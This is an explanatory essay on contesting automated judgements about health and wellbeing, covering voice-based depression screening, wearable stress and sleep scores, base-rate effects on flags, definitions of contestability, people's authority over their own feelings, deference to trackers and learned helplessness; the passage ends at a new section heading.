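# Contesting automated judgements about one's own health and wellbeing

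## Automated judgements about a person and what it means to contest one

An automated judgement is a statement about a person that software produces, such as a stress score on a watch, a warning of possible diabetes or an insurer's refusal to pay for more care. Contestability is the practical ability of the person concerned, the decision subject, to challenge such a judgement after it is made and have it reconsidered and, if wrong, changed. Researchers in computing, philosophy and law have discussed the idea mostly in relation to loans, hiring and public services. Health and wellbeing add a complication because people usually have some idea whether they are miserable, whereas a loan applicant cannot feel whether she will repay in five years' time.

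A hypothetical phone app asks "How was your day?", records half a minute of the answer and tells the user that they are probably depressed. All the parts of such an app already exist. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested software that checks at least 25 seconds of a person's reply to that question for signs of depression. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi, the company that made the software. *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, 2026) describes language models that use the text on teenagers' phones to forecast depressed moods in the coming days. The researchers are now building an app to act on the forecasts. There are several steps between the user's voice and the words on the screen, and each can go wrong in a different way.

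### From a recording to a label

Mazur and colleagues enrolled 85,530 people in their study. Of the 21,472 who met the entry rules, the researchers dropped 6,574 because their audio files were invalid. The accuracy figures therefore describe people with usable recordings, while an app in daily use also has to deal with everybody else. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, ran a different speech model on recorded calls between a US health insurer's members and its case managers. They estimated that about 3% of the recordings they analysed should have been excluded, including voicemails, conversations through an interpreter and calls with minors. For software that tracks a phone's movements, missing data are unevenly distributed across social groups, and models tend not to transfer between operating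 systems or generations of hardware, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*.

The software then reduces the signal to features, which are measurable properties such as the length of pauses. In *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction*, Terhorst, Messner and colleagues (2025) give the example of time at home, calculated from GPS, and concede that it is unclear which features should be used to predict depression severity. One difficulty is that behaviour has many causes. A week indoors may mean depression, influenza or a new baby. A slow and halting voice may mean a sore throat, and Mazur and colleagues collected no information on other conditions that affect speech. Some models also make this step harder to inspect. The acoustic half of the model that Karlin and colleagues tested takes in the raw sound, so it has no "average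 pause" value that a user could read and dispute.

The next step is a score, which in the voice tool is a number between 0 and 1. Its makers trained the model on recordings from people who had also filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question form about symptoms of depression. The form is scored from 0 to 27, and they counted 10 or more as moderate to severe depression. So the model estimates how someone would fill in the form, which is itself a screening test. The form's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it clears) are each about 88%. Measured against the form, the voice model had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%. It missed about four in ten of the men whose forms pointed to depression and about a quarter of the women. Among people whose forms did not point to depression, it wrongly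 flagged 31% of the women and 16% of the men.

Those figures come from one population, and models of this kind often perform worse on others. The GLOBEM benchmark tested 18 algorithms on four datasets from phones and wearables, and *PULSE* (2026) reports that many of the depression results were near chance when an algorithm was tested on a dataset other than its own. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a similar finding, that GPS-based predictions were substantially worse in a large, varied sample than in a smaller sample of students. Few researchers run such checks. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* reports that the median study had about 60 participants and that only 2% of studies had any external validation. A 2025 systematic review, *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, covered studies that had followed people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks.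 Of 12,997 articles, nine qualified, and only one of those studies distinguished between worsening, relapse and recovery.

A score becomes a judgement about a person only when someone sets a cutoff. In their voice study, Mazur and colleagues used two cutoffs, so that the software reported "Signs of Depression Detected" above 0.5631, "Signs of Depression Not Detected" below 0.4449, and recommended further evaluation in between. The accuracy figures leave out the 920 of 4,456 people in the validation set who fell in that middle band. Withholding a yes or no is sensible in a clinic, because a doctor can take over. An app that must give everyone an answer would probably do worse than the published numbers. The questionnaire cutoff is also a choice. *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* (2026) uses a weekly version of the PHQ-9 and puts anyone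 above 4 in the group "follow-up-needed". Someone with a total of 7 needs follow-up by that standard but falls below the voice study's cutoff for depression.

Scores of 0.57 and 0.97 both produce the label "Detected", so the label drops most of the information in the score. A score of 0.57 does not mean a 57% chance of depression unless someone has checked that about 57 of every 100 people with that score are depressed. "Signs consistent with depression" is also easily read as "probably depressed", although Mazur and colleagues stress that their tool is no substitute for a clinical interview.

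Other people may then act on the label. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, Kintsugi described software that runs in the background of a telehealth or care-management call and sends the clinician a cue, "invisible to the patient". The same slides mention a separate test against a structured clinical interview, which is a better standard than a questionnaire. Karlin and colleagues scored only old calls, which members had allowed the insurer to record for quality and training, but their project shows how close such scoring is to an insurer's ordinary business. Their model's estimates differed from the true questionnaire totals by about four points on average. The severity bands are five points wide, so a typical error could move a person from mild to moderate.

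### How much one flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of those who take it have the condition. Suppose 1,000 people use the app, 100 of them are depressed, and the app has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, a better performance than the voice tool's.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
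| Not flagged | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The app flags 215 people, of whom 80 are depressed and 135 are not. The flag is informative because it raises a user's chance of being depressed from 10% to about 37%. But that is still less than half, so it is false to tell flagged users in general that they are probably depressed.

Something similar would happen to the real tool outside its study. Just over 45% of the participants scored above 10 on the questionnaire, and in that sample 69.3% of the flags were correct. Mazur and colleagues recruited through social media and suspect that depressed people were more likely to take part. They compare the 45% with a figure of 8.6% for major depressive episodes in the United States. If the rate among the people screened were 8.6%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about one flag in five would be correct.

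All 215 users flagged by the invented app see the same screen. The 135 who are not depressed have a sound objection, and some of the other 80 will object sincerely but mistakenly. The base rate is therefore a good reason to let flagged users ask for a second look, but it doesn't help decide what that second look should find. The app also gave a wrong result to the 20 depressed users it missed, who are the least likely to complain because the message they got was comforting.

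### Readings, predictions and decisions

What counts as a mistake depends on the kind of output. Some outputs estimate a person's current or recent state, such as stress, mood or last night's sleep. Popa (2026), in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*, describes a University of Ottawa system that combines heart rate, tone of voice and text to detect distress and offer support before the user asks. Users of such a system can compare its estimate with how they feel, though the comparison is only as reliable as their sense of their own state.

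Users have less to go on when they contest a diagnosis or a risk prediction. In September 2026, Google's Pixel Watch began to report trends in blood pressure and insulin resistance, and the quality of breathing during sleep, as the company announced in *Our new health and safety tools are live* (Weaver, 2026). *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes* (Mehta, 2026) explains that the tools are meant to predict conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and sleep apnea. Nobody can feel insulin resistance, so a wearer who doubts the warning needs a blood test. A single outcome also can't refute a risk prediction, since a person with a 20% risk of diabetes is more likely to stay free of it than to develop it. The wearer can still question whether the inputs were right and whether the model works for people like them.

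Decisions give or withhold something, such as a place on a treatment programme, another week of rehabilitation or a grade. A decision can be wrong even when the inference behind it is right, because the rule connecting the two may be bad. One kind of output can also turn into another. A low mood score begins as a reading, but a clinician may treat it as a sign of illness, and an insurer could use it to decide who gets a call from a nurse. A user who didn't mind the score at first may then have good reason to contest it.

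### What contesting is, and what merely resembles it

The words "real ability" in the definition of contestability rule out many cases. A patient who does not know that software scored the call cannot contest the score. A "not accurate?" button that files the complaint but leaves the label in place only lets the user complain. A judgement is fixed if the decision subject cannot correct it, dispute it or have it reviewed, however gently the app words it.

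An explanation gives the reasons for a result. The app might add that the user paused often, or it might offer a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output (for example, with shorter pauses, the label would have been "Not Detected"). An explanation can help someone argue against a result, and they may be unable to argue without one. Pursuit (2021), a University of Melbourne publication, describes how seven Houston teachers and their union won a case over dismissals based on a performance algorithm. The vendor treated the algorithm's workings as trade secrets, and the teachers argued that they could not "meaningfully challenge" what they could not see. However, a user may fully understand a result and still have no way to change it.

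*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines justifying a model as showing that its use across a whole population is defensible, which is the responsibility of developers and institutions. A health service might well justify the invented app on the ground that it finds 80 of every 100 depressed users, but that would not answer an objection from any of the 135.

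Recourse is advice on what to change about oneself so that a future judgement comes out differently. Huang and Grote distinguish it from contesting by time, since recourse concerns the next decision and contesting concerns one already made. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what people assume. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct and wants to know what to do about it, while someone who contests presumes that the decision may be wrong and looks for evidence against it. In lending, recourse can be worth having, because a person who pays off old debts may become a safer borrower as well as a higher-scoring one. It makes little sense with the voice app, because a user who learns to pause less will get a cheerful label without feeling any different.

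Opting out stops future judgements but leaves existing ones in place, including any that have reached a medical record. The user also loses whatever benefit the app provided. A clinician's override is closer to contestability because it changes a result, but only the clinician can use it, so it doesn't help a patient whose doctor agrees with the software. People in health care seem prone to confuse override with contestability. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics and found that some respondents from the health sector discussed how clinicians, rather than decision subjects, might contest a system's output.

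### Two narrow definitions

Freiesleben and colleagues define precisely when a decision is wrong. Their examples are loans and exam cheating, but the definitions also apply to the depression app. Let y be the true state, 1 if the person is depressed and 0 if not. Let x be the person's true features, p(x) the actual probability of depression among people with those features, and τ the decision maker's chosen threshold. A decision is normatively correct if it equals y. It is epistemically correct if it follows the rule "1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0". The software has access to neither p nor x, so it uses an estimated probability p̂ and recorded features x̃, and decides 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ and 0 otherwise. A person can contest the decision on normative grounds when it differs from y, and on epistemic grounds when it differs from the decision based on p(x).

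The distinction separates two similar complaints about being flagged for depression from a voice recording. One user is well but has always spoken slowly. If enough people who speak as she does are depressed, the flag is epistemically correct even though she isn't depressed, and she will need evidence from outside the recording to contest it. Another user recorded his answer next to a building site. Clean audio would have put him below the threshold for a flag, so he can object without first settling whether he is depressed.

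Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical norms aside, so they do not ask where τ should lie or whether anyone should be making the decision. As they point out, this has a practical advantage, because most disputes never reach a court and a decision maker can hardly refuse to be held to its own principles. The scheme fits depression less well than it fits loans. A borrower repays or defaults, whereas depression comes in degrees, and researchers disagree about where it begins, as the cut-offs of 4 and 10 show. Often no record gives the value of y.

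Huang and Grote define a decision as contestable when the person it concerns receives information that can serve as "a basis" for demanding its revocation, which includes review, correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure. They describe recourse as cooperative and contesting as adversarial, because an institution may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes. They require only enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review, not enough to overturn the result. This lower standard suits the invented app. A flagged user who replies "I feel fine" has proved very little, but a serious possibility of error is easy to show when 135 of 215 flags are false.

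Information is of little use, however, if there is no one to receive it. Huang and Grote allow for this by speaking only of a basis for a demand and leaving the rest to background conditions such as law. In practice, those conditions can disappear. More than 80 schools across Cincinnati used an app that analysed counselling sessions to assess students' risk of suicide. Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* reports that the company behind the app emptied its office and took down its website two months after the newspaper's investigation. By then, a student with perfect evidence of a mistake would have had no company to send it to. Kintsugi has also shut down its commercial operations, and its founder, Chang, announced the open release of its core work in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*. Others can now build on the model, and a person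 it misjudges will have to take the matter up with whoever is running it. The definition of contestability therefore has to include the ability to get a result changed, as well as good reasons for changing it.

### One result or the whole system

Other writers think that a challenge to a finished result comes too late. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues that the means of contesting must be a requirement at each stage of a system's life. As Lyons and colleagues describe his proposal, a representative sample of stakeholders would help design the system, which should expose risks early and leave less to contest afterwards. Alfrink and colleagues, who also list features for such systems, take a similarly broad view. They see contestability as a protection against unaccountable and illegitimate decisions as well as error, and they would secure it through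 human intervention and a continuing relationship between the people subject to decisions and the people in control. Huang and Grote reject this breadth on practical grounds. The information that would justify a model for a whole population may be quite different from what one person needs to dispute one result, and a designer who confuses the two may supply neither.

The voice tool gives some support to both sides. No man could have discovered from his own result that the model misses four in ten depressed men, because a false "Not Detected" looks the same as a true one. Finding this took a comparison of thousands of people, and only someone with a say over the system could do anything about it. But a woman with a false label in her file should not have to wait for a redesign. It seems best to keep the word "contestability" for the individual's challenge and to recognise that some errors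 will be found only by examining the system.

Organisations that may have to run such procedures do not agree on the scope either. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, one of which called for an efficient process by which a person could challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Lyons and colleagues read the 116 published submissions, out of more than 130 received, and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or similar terms. Some respondents treated contestability as an end in itself, even a democratic right, and others as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. Many wanted the scope to go beyond "use or output". Microsoft thought "the algorithm" was too narrow and preferred to refer to the AI system. Others wanted people to be able to challenge the training data, the decision rules, the human role in deployment,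 and effects on whole groups. The sample leans heavily towards universities and companies, as Lyons and colleagues acknowledge, and contains little from the people such systems affect most. It therefore shows the range of opinion better than it shows how common each opinion is.

A user of the depression app may object to the data ("I had a cold"), the inference ("I always talk like this"), the rule ("a score of 0.57 should not be enough to alert my doctor") or the use of the system at all ("my insurer has no business scoring my voice"). A new recording might settle the complaint about the cold within a minute, but no recording could answer the complaint about the insurer, and the app's developer may lack the authority to answer it. This difficulty is an old one in the literature. Pursuit asks on what grounds anyone can contest a decision if the algorithm did exactly what its makers programmed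 it to do. A procedure that accepts only complaints about data and inference gives people no way to contest the rule or the use of the system.

The submissions also left open which judgements are serious enough to qualify. Respondents supported a right to contest decisions with a significant impact, and the Consumer Policy Research Centre asked whether the consumer, the service or someone else would decide what counts as significant. For wellbeing software this could matter more than any other point of definition, because a company may regard a nightly stress score as trivial while the person who reads it every morning does not. Respondents also disagreed about who may bring a challenge. Several wanted class actions, or representatives who could act for people without the time or money to do so, and the Victorian Information Commissioner's office would have allowed challenges from people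 whom an algorithm might affect in future. A forum convened by the consultancy KPMG objected to leaving the whole burden with those who had suffered the harm. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists saw no need for a new process in medicine, where patients can already complain to the practitioners' regulator or a health ombudsman. That route depends on having a clinician to complain about, and the user of a phone app may not have one.

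## How far people are the authority on their own health and feelings

A person who disputes an automated judgement about their health often has little evidence except their own word. The user of a depression app says that she feels fine, or the wearer of a watch insists that he was not stressed at three o'clock. How good that evidence is depends on what the judgement is about. A watch records its wearer's pulse all night while he sleeps, and its maker can compare him with many thousands of other people. The record doesn't show why his heart sped up in the afternoon, but he knows that someone had just offered him a job and that he was delighted.

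### What first-person authority covers

Philosophers call the special standing of a person's own report on what they feel or experience "first-person authority". If a friend says she has a headache, it would be odd to ask for her evidence and odder still to tell her she is mistaken. Her remark that her blood pressure is fine has no such standing, although it is also about her. Few philosophers now accept the strong version of the idea, usually traced to Descartes, that people cannot be wrong about the contents of their own minds. Donald Davidson's essay "First Person Authority" (1984) defends a presumption that speakers are right about their own attitudes. Other evidence can defeat the presumption, but whoever disagrees with the speaker has to produce it.

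If people are the authority on their own minds only because they can observe them better than anyone else can, a more accurate sensor could in principle replace them. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that much of their authority comes from agency instead. A woman who wonders whether she resents her sister thinks about what her sister did, and in reaching an answer she partly makes up her mind. An accurate forecast of her answer would not do that for her. The argument works well for beliefs, intentions and resentments, but less well for pain or tiredness, because people don't decide to be in pain or tired.

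Even reports of current feelings can be wrong. In "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes denying, after honest reflection, that he is angry about having to do the dishes. His wife thinks he is, and he concedes that she reads his face better than he introspects. A camera might be able to do the same, but his wife can do it because she has known him for years, and he comes to agree with her.

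People are much less reliable about past feelings and about causes. *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (Hollis, 2018), a doctoral thesis on stress and mood trackers, reviews the psychological evidence. In one experiment, people who had a demanding mental task relied on gender stereotypes when they recalled how they had felt moments before. In another, women remembered the previous month's moods in line with their general beliefs about menstruation, although their daily logs showed no such relationship. Wishful thinking also makes people less accurate. They judge their intelligence less accurately than their extraversion, a subject less likely to flatter or hurt them. "I feel low" is therefore better evidence than "I have felt low for weeks". The PHQ-9, the questionnaire behind the voice tool, asks about the past two weeks, so it relies on memory as well as feeling.

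### Who has the better evidence

| Claim | The person's evidence | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| "You are stressed" or "You are tired" | Present experience | Signs of bodily arousal or slowed reactions, which fit several feelings |
| "That phone call upset you" | The history behind the call and what it meant | Patterns over time that the person may have missed |
| "You slept for six hours" | An impression put together after waking | Movement, pulse or brain activity through the night |
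| "Your blood pressure is high" | Almost none | Repeated readings with a cuff |
| "You have a tumour" | Symptoms and family history | Scans and tissue samples |

The person's advantage shrinks down the table, but authority is shared to some extent in every row. A driver knows best whether she feels tired, but she is a poor judge of her fitness to drive because people can feel alert while their reactions are slow. Someone may know exactly why a phone call hurt without noticing that such calls always follow a bad night. Software could help people notice such patterns, though a chart may not be enough. Hollis cites a study in which people who monitored several kinds of data about themselves learned nothing from it, while people asked to think directly about sleep and mood identified the connection more accurately.

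Even in the lower rows, the person usually knows something useful about the measurement. A patient cannot feel high blood pressure, but he can report that he ran up the stairs before the reading. A woman who finds a lump gives her doctor a reason to investigate, and a biopsy will show what it is.

### A racing heart

Stress scores from wearable devices are a test case for the first row, because they usually begin as measurements of bodily arousal. Skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, remains among the most established signals for automatic stress monitoring, according to *Beyond the Raw Waveform* (2026). It responds to both pleasant and unpleasant excitement. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025) notes that some companies have interpreted this kind of data as stress and others as excitement.

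Scores based on heart data have the same weakness. *Are you stressed or just excited?* followed 95 healthy students in the Netherlands for 28 days, asking about their emotions five times a day while their watches recorded Garmin's stress score. The score was associated with positive emotions of moderate or high intensity, but not with negative emotions, which are what most people mean by stress.

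Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a larger study, *Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data*, which compared a Garmin watch with the self-reports of 781 students over three months. The students answered short questions on their phones four times a day, as part of a project to build an early warning system for depression (Leiden University, 2025). For most of them, the watch's measure of stress and their own were only very weakly related, according to a passage from the research quoted in Khaleej Times' *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025). The watch was a 2018 model (the5krunner, *Garmin Vivosmart can't measure stress*, 2025), so newer sensors may do better. However, in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), Garmin's score also added only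 marginally to predictions of felt stress, and plain heart rate did better.

A weak correlation between wearable readings and self-reports doesn't prove that either measure is wrong. The body can be under strain without the person feeling it, and a student answering on a phone between lectures may not think very hard. The trouble comes from using "stressed" for both the bodily strain and the feeling. If the word describes a feeling, a wearer who says he was excited has better evidence than the watch, which measured his pulse correctly but mislabelled it. He would have no reason to object if the app reported only that his heart rate was high for forty minutes.

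Fitbit partly separates detecting when arousal occurs from identifying the emotion, which it leaves to the wearer. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) describes an algorithm trained on people taking the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory procedure for provoking stress. The algorithm is designed to detect sudden arousal while allowing for exercise, water and a loose strap. When the watch detects an event, it invites the wearer to reflect and log a mood, which may be positive or negative.

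### Poor sleep that looks normal

In insomnia, people's estimates of their sleep can differ from the recording, even though how long they slept has a definite answer. Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023), in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, enrolled 113 adults with significant insomnia symptoms. At the start, their diaries showed an average of 6 hours 19 minutes of sleep a night, about 39 minutes less than their Fitbits recorded. They thought they took an average of 47 minutes to fall asleep, but a headband that measured brain activity recorded an average of 23 minutes. Estimates of how many people with insomnia show such a gap range from 9% to 50%.

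On average, these people probably sleep for more minutes than they think, but the devices account for some of the difference. Fitbits overestimate sleep in people with insomnia, and the gap in total sleep was only 21 minutes when the researchers used the headband. The brain may also show fast, wake-like rhythms during what the usual scoring counts as sleep, so a patient who says that she lay half awake all night could be noticing something real that the scoring misses. Spina and colleagues therefore use the phrase "sleep–wake state discrepancy", which does not imply that either the person or the measurement is mistaken.

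Clinicians diagnose insomnia from what patients report in interviews, questionnaires and diaries, so a normal sleep recording does not refute the complaint. The recording can rule out some explanations and may show that the patient underestimates her hours of sleep, but she still sleeps badly in the sense that brought her to the clinic. Other people report longer or better sleep than the sensors detect.

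### Illness that affects insight

Some conditions damage the judgement a person would use to contest a result. After certain strokes, patients deny that a paralysed arm is paralysed. People in a manic episode may feel magnificent and reject any suggestion that they are ill. They are probably right about how they feel, but their authority over their own feelings does not extend to the claim that nothing is wrong. Depression can be a less dramatic example. A man who is not sad and says he feels fine may still meet the criteria through loss of interest, poor sleep, exhaustion and other symptoms.

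If a system treats every denial as a symptom, no denial can count against its judgement, and the person in practice has no way to change it. A claim that someone's insight is impaired therefore needs separate evidence, such as a change in behaviour that relatives have noticed or a doctor's examination. Impaired insight is also rarely total. A patient who wrongly denies being psychotic may be right that her medication makes her restless, and she is still the person best placed to report it.

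### Deference to machines

Several experiments suggest that many people will not say so when a machine gets their feelings wrong, although the argument so far has assumed that they will. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three emotional events from the past few days while a "mood meter" moved on the screen. They told participants that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative the writing was, but the meter moved at random whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters. The median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

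Some participants had tested the meter by typing cheerful words, and they still believed in it. They also made excuses for it. "I did not give it enough to work with," one wrote. Three wrote as if the meter could see past their words to how they really felt. The study provides little evidence of how common such trust is, because it had only 12 volunteers, four of whom were there mainly to help fix the design. But it does show that users who test a meter informally may not discover that it has no information in it.

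A later, larger study, *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018), began with a survey of 188 people, many of whom expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively. Among those who wanted an emotion tracker, 63% gave self-understanding as their main reason, according to figures in Hollis's thesis, whereas people who wanted to track calories mostly wanted to improve. One respondent explained, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions." Someone who buys a tracker because they are unsure what they feel has little basis for disputing its readings.

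In the experiment, 64 people received feedback based on their skin conductance. Hollis's thesis describes equipment from this line of research, in which the user pinches a small sensor between thumb and forefinger and a watch vibrates when conductance rises. One group was told that the system detected when they were "stressed", another that it detected when they were "alert and engaged", and a control group was given no interpretation. The label significantly affected the emotions people reported. According to Dritsa and Houben's summary, the negative label increased stress and the positive one reduced it. Participants described ways of testing the system but deferred to it anyway, and some overrode their own judgement because they thought it had privileged information about their emotions.

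The label may have changed only what people said, or it may have changed what they felt. Other studies make the second possibility plausible. Dritsa and Houben cite an experiment in which false feedback of a slow heart rate reduced people's anxiety during a stressful task, and Wang, Zhang and Macdonald found that a fast heartbeat, presented by vibration or sound, could raise both anxiety and heart rate. If the label changes the feeling, a user who agrees that she is stressed may be telling the truth, but her agreement is no longer independent evidence that the reading was right. An app that shows its score before asking "Does this seem accurate?" will produce some of the agreement it collects.

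Howell, Devendorf and colleagues (2018), in *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection*, tried to build a display that people would question. Their display, Ripple, is a shirt with three dark stripes on the sleeve that turn white when the wearer's skin conductance suddenly rises, then fade back over about nine minutes. They gave it no emotion labels and a deliberately crude algorithm. They told wearers that sunshine or a breeze could affect the stripes, and provided hidden buttons to trigger or cancel the colour change. Seventeen people, mostly pairs of friends or spouses, wore the shirts for 8 to 20 hours over two days, kept diaries and gave interviews.

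Some wearers used the shirt much as the designers had hoped. One woman's stripes changed while she and her husband were discussing a house move. She took this as a sign of her stress, and they talked about how he could support her. Two wearers found no pattern. But no one dismissed an emotional reading by attributing it to the weather, and several people thought the lack of a change revealed something about their character. Erika, whose shirt stayed dark for most of the first meeting, remembered thinking, "Oh my God, I have no feelings." When a stripe finally turned white, she exclaimed, "Yes! I have emotions!" The researchers had explained that the shirt responded to excitement, but Erika and another wearer didn't consider that they might have been calm.

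Howell and colleagues chose these episodes to provoke discussion, and they did not check the wearers' interpretations against the sensor data. The wearers also had only two days to learn to ignore the shirt. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that vague output and a few warnings will keep users the authority on their own feelings.

Not everybody defers to automated judgements. Dritsa and Houben cite research on exercise in which people with strong bodily awareness trusted their feelings over the device and used it mainly to confirm what they already thought. Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, interviewed social media users about software that infers emotions from posts. Some assumed that modern AI must be accurate, while others doubted that any technology could detect inner feelings. Grill and Andalibi also cite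 a study in which students, without being asked, questioned the accuracy of an emotion recognition system used in education. Attitudes may have changed since 2018, and they seem to depend on the stakes.

Unlike the older displays, a chatbot that tells someone "you sound anxious" can give reasons and reply to objections, which might make its judgement easier to dispute or harder to resist. The experiments with meters and shirts cannot show which effect is more likely, but they are a reason to ask users how they feel before offering them a word for it.

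### False sleep scores and help with real ones

The evidence is mixed on whether a false report of a terrible night's sleep makes people feel worse, as it should if they believed every score. *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment on people with insomnia. Those who received negative feedback, supposedly from a device, reported worse daytime functioning and were sleepier and more fatigued than those who received positive feedback.

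Robson and colleagues then ran a pilot with healthy sleepers. Participants kept sleep diaries for a week, believing they were helping to develop a scoring algorithm, and then received an email with an invented score. Half were meant to see 92 out of 100 with a smiling face, and the others 22 out of 100 with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people whose data the researchers could analyse, the bad score had no detectable effect on racing thoughts at bedtime or on reported sleep over the following week. Those given 22 then reported an average of 7 hours 43 minutes a night, slightly more than before.

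This is some evidence that a bad score doesn't always affect people. But participants saw it only once, the researchers could not tell how long anyone looked at it, and a study of this size could miss a small effect. The participants also described themselves as good sleepers, yet they averaged 9.3 on a standard sleep-quality questionnaire, where researchers usually take anything above 5 as a sign of poor sleep. The finding may not apply to someone already worried about sleep who gets a score from a tracker every morning. Clinicians coined the term "orthosomnia" in 2017 for patients whose sleep data had led them into "a perfectionistic quest for the ideal sleep".

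Hollis's two later experiments also give some reason for caution about predicting harm. One used a stress tracker during a mathematics test, and the other used a mood-tracking app over 21 days. Some participants were told the goal was to reduce stress or feel more positive, and others that it was to know themselves better. Well-being did not differ significantly between the groups. However, these experiments varied the tracker's stated purpose and did not give people false readings.

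Spina and colleagues tested whether real data could help when someone explained them. Both groups wore Fitbits for five weeks. The control group could not see its data and received education about sleep habits. The other group could see its data and had a session with a trainee psychologist on why diaries and sensors differ, followed by weekly reports that plotted the two together. Both groups began with scores of about 17 on a questionnaire about insomnia severity. At the end, the group that saw its data scored 11.2 and the control group 13.3, adjusted for starting scores. This was a medium effect of 0.51 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.85 typical of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. About 59% of the group that saw its data still met the criteria for insomnia disorder, compared with 78% of the controls.

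The treated group's insomnia improved more than the controls', but the gap between felt and recorded sleep was no smaller in the treated group, so the guidance probably did not work by correcting a misperception. Participants said that it reduced their worry. The extra attention may also have helped, because the main session lasted about an hour for the treated group and half an hour for the controls, and everyone knew which treatment they were getting. Anxiety, depression and daytime impairment improved no more in the treated group than among the controls.

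Guidance also seems important for data about emotions. *Mindfulness-based stress reduction training supplemented with physiological signals from smartwatch improves mindfulness* (2025) suggests that watching bodily signals may help people recognise negative emotions, but warns that paying too much attention to these signals may worsen anxiety. The insomnia trial offers a more promising model than a score alone, because it put the patient's own account next to the sensor data and gave reasons why the two might differ.

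### Which outputs the person should settle

People should have the last word on how they feel now and on what an event means to them. They can be wrong about both, as Schwitzgebel's example shows, but a wearable device doesn't provide better evidence than their own account. If the wearer says he was excited, the app should drop the word "stressed" but can keep the heart rate reading. His answer is more reliable if he gives it before he sees the label.

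For a second group of judgements, the person's account is essential but not conclusive evidence. This group includes judgements about depression, the severity of insomnia, fitness to drive, and patterns in mood over several months. Each depends on the person's experience and on something else, such as diagnostic criteria, memory or performance, so an assessor who accepts the account without question may miss an illness.

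Assessing sleep duration, blood pressure, insulin resistance or tumours requires measurements or tests. The person can still report a loose strap or a missed symptom, and can ask for a better test, but sincere disagreement will not change the reading. A single app can raise both questions that its user can settle and questions that need outside assessment. A woman whom the voice app flags can settle whether she feels low today, but finding out whether she has depression takes a clinical interview, in which her answers are much of the evidence.

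## Helplessness and the sense of control

If a man knows he was excited but his watch keeps labelling him stressed whatever he enters, he may eventually stop entering anything. Most people would call him helpless, but psychologists have used that word in a narrower sense since the 1960s, based on experiments with electric shocks and loud noise. Applying those findings to the man and his watch requires several inferences, some of which have very little evidence to support them.

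### What the word means

Helplessness is about control, which *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) defines using two probabilities. P(O | A) is the probability of an outcome when someone performs an act, and P(O | not A) is its probability when they don't. The person has some control over the outcome if these probabilities differ for at least one act available to them, and no control otherwise.

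Suppose a "stressed" label disappears by morning on 60% of the days when the wearer presses "not accurate", and on 60% of the days when he doesn't. Pressing the button has no effect, but it seems to work because the label often disappears afterwards. To find this out, he would have to leave some wrong labels uncontested, which an annoyed user is unlikely to do.

In the original theory, learned helplessness sets in when a person or animal learns that acting makes no difference, expects this to stay true, and so stops trying, even in a new situation where trying would work. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, sorted the consequences into motivational, cognitive and emotional ones. Roughly, the sufferer tries less often, is slow to notice when trying works, and is distressed. The review *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (2025) adds that people can keep perceiving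 a lack of control when control is possible.

Disappointment differs from helplessness because it is a reaction to a bad result. A woman who loses one appeal may be bitterly disappointed and still lodge another the same afternoon. Distrust also differs, because it is a belief about the system. A man who thinks his watch is inaccurate may happily ignore it, while a patient may trust an insurer's software completely and still feel that nothing she does could change its decision.

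Resignation is harder to tell apart from helplessness, because a resigned user has also stopped trying. But she has a reason for stopping, and it is a good one if the output really can't be changed. The difference appears when circumstances change. If the company tells her that the correction button now works, she will probably use it. A helpless user won't try, or will try once and not realise that it worked. A company that receives no complaints about its scores therefore can't tell whether its users are helpless, resigned or satisfied.

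### Dogs, students and a button that did nothing

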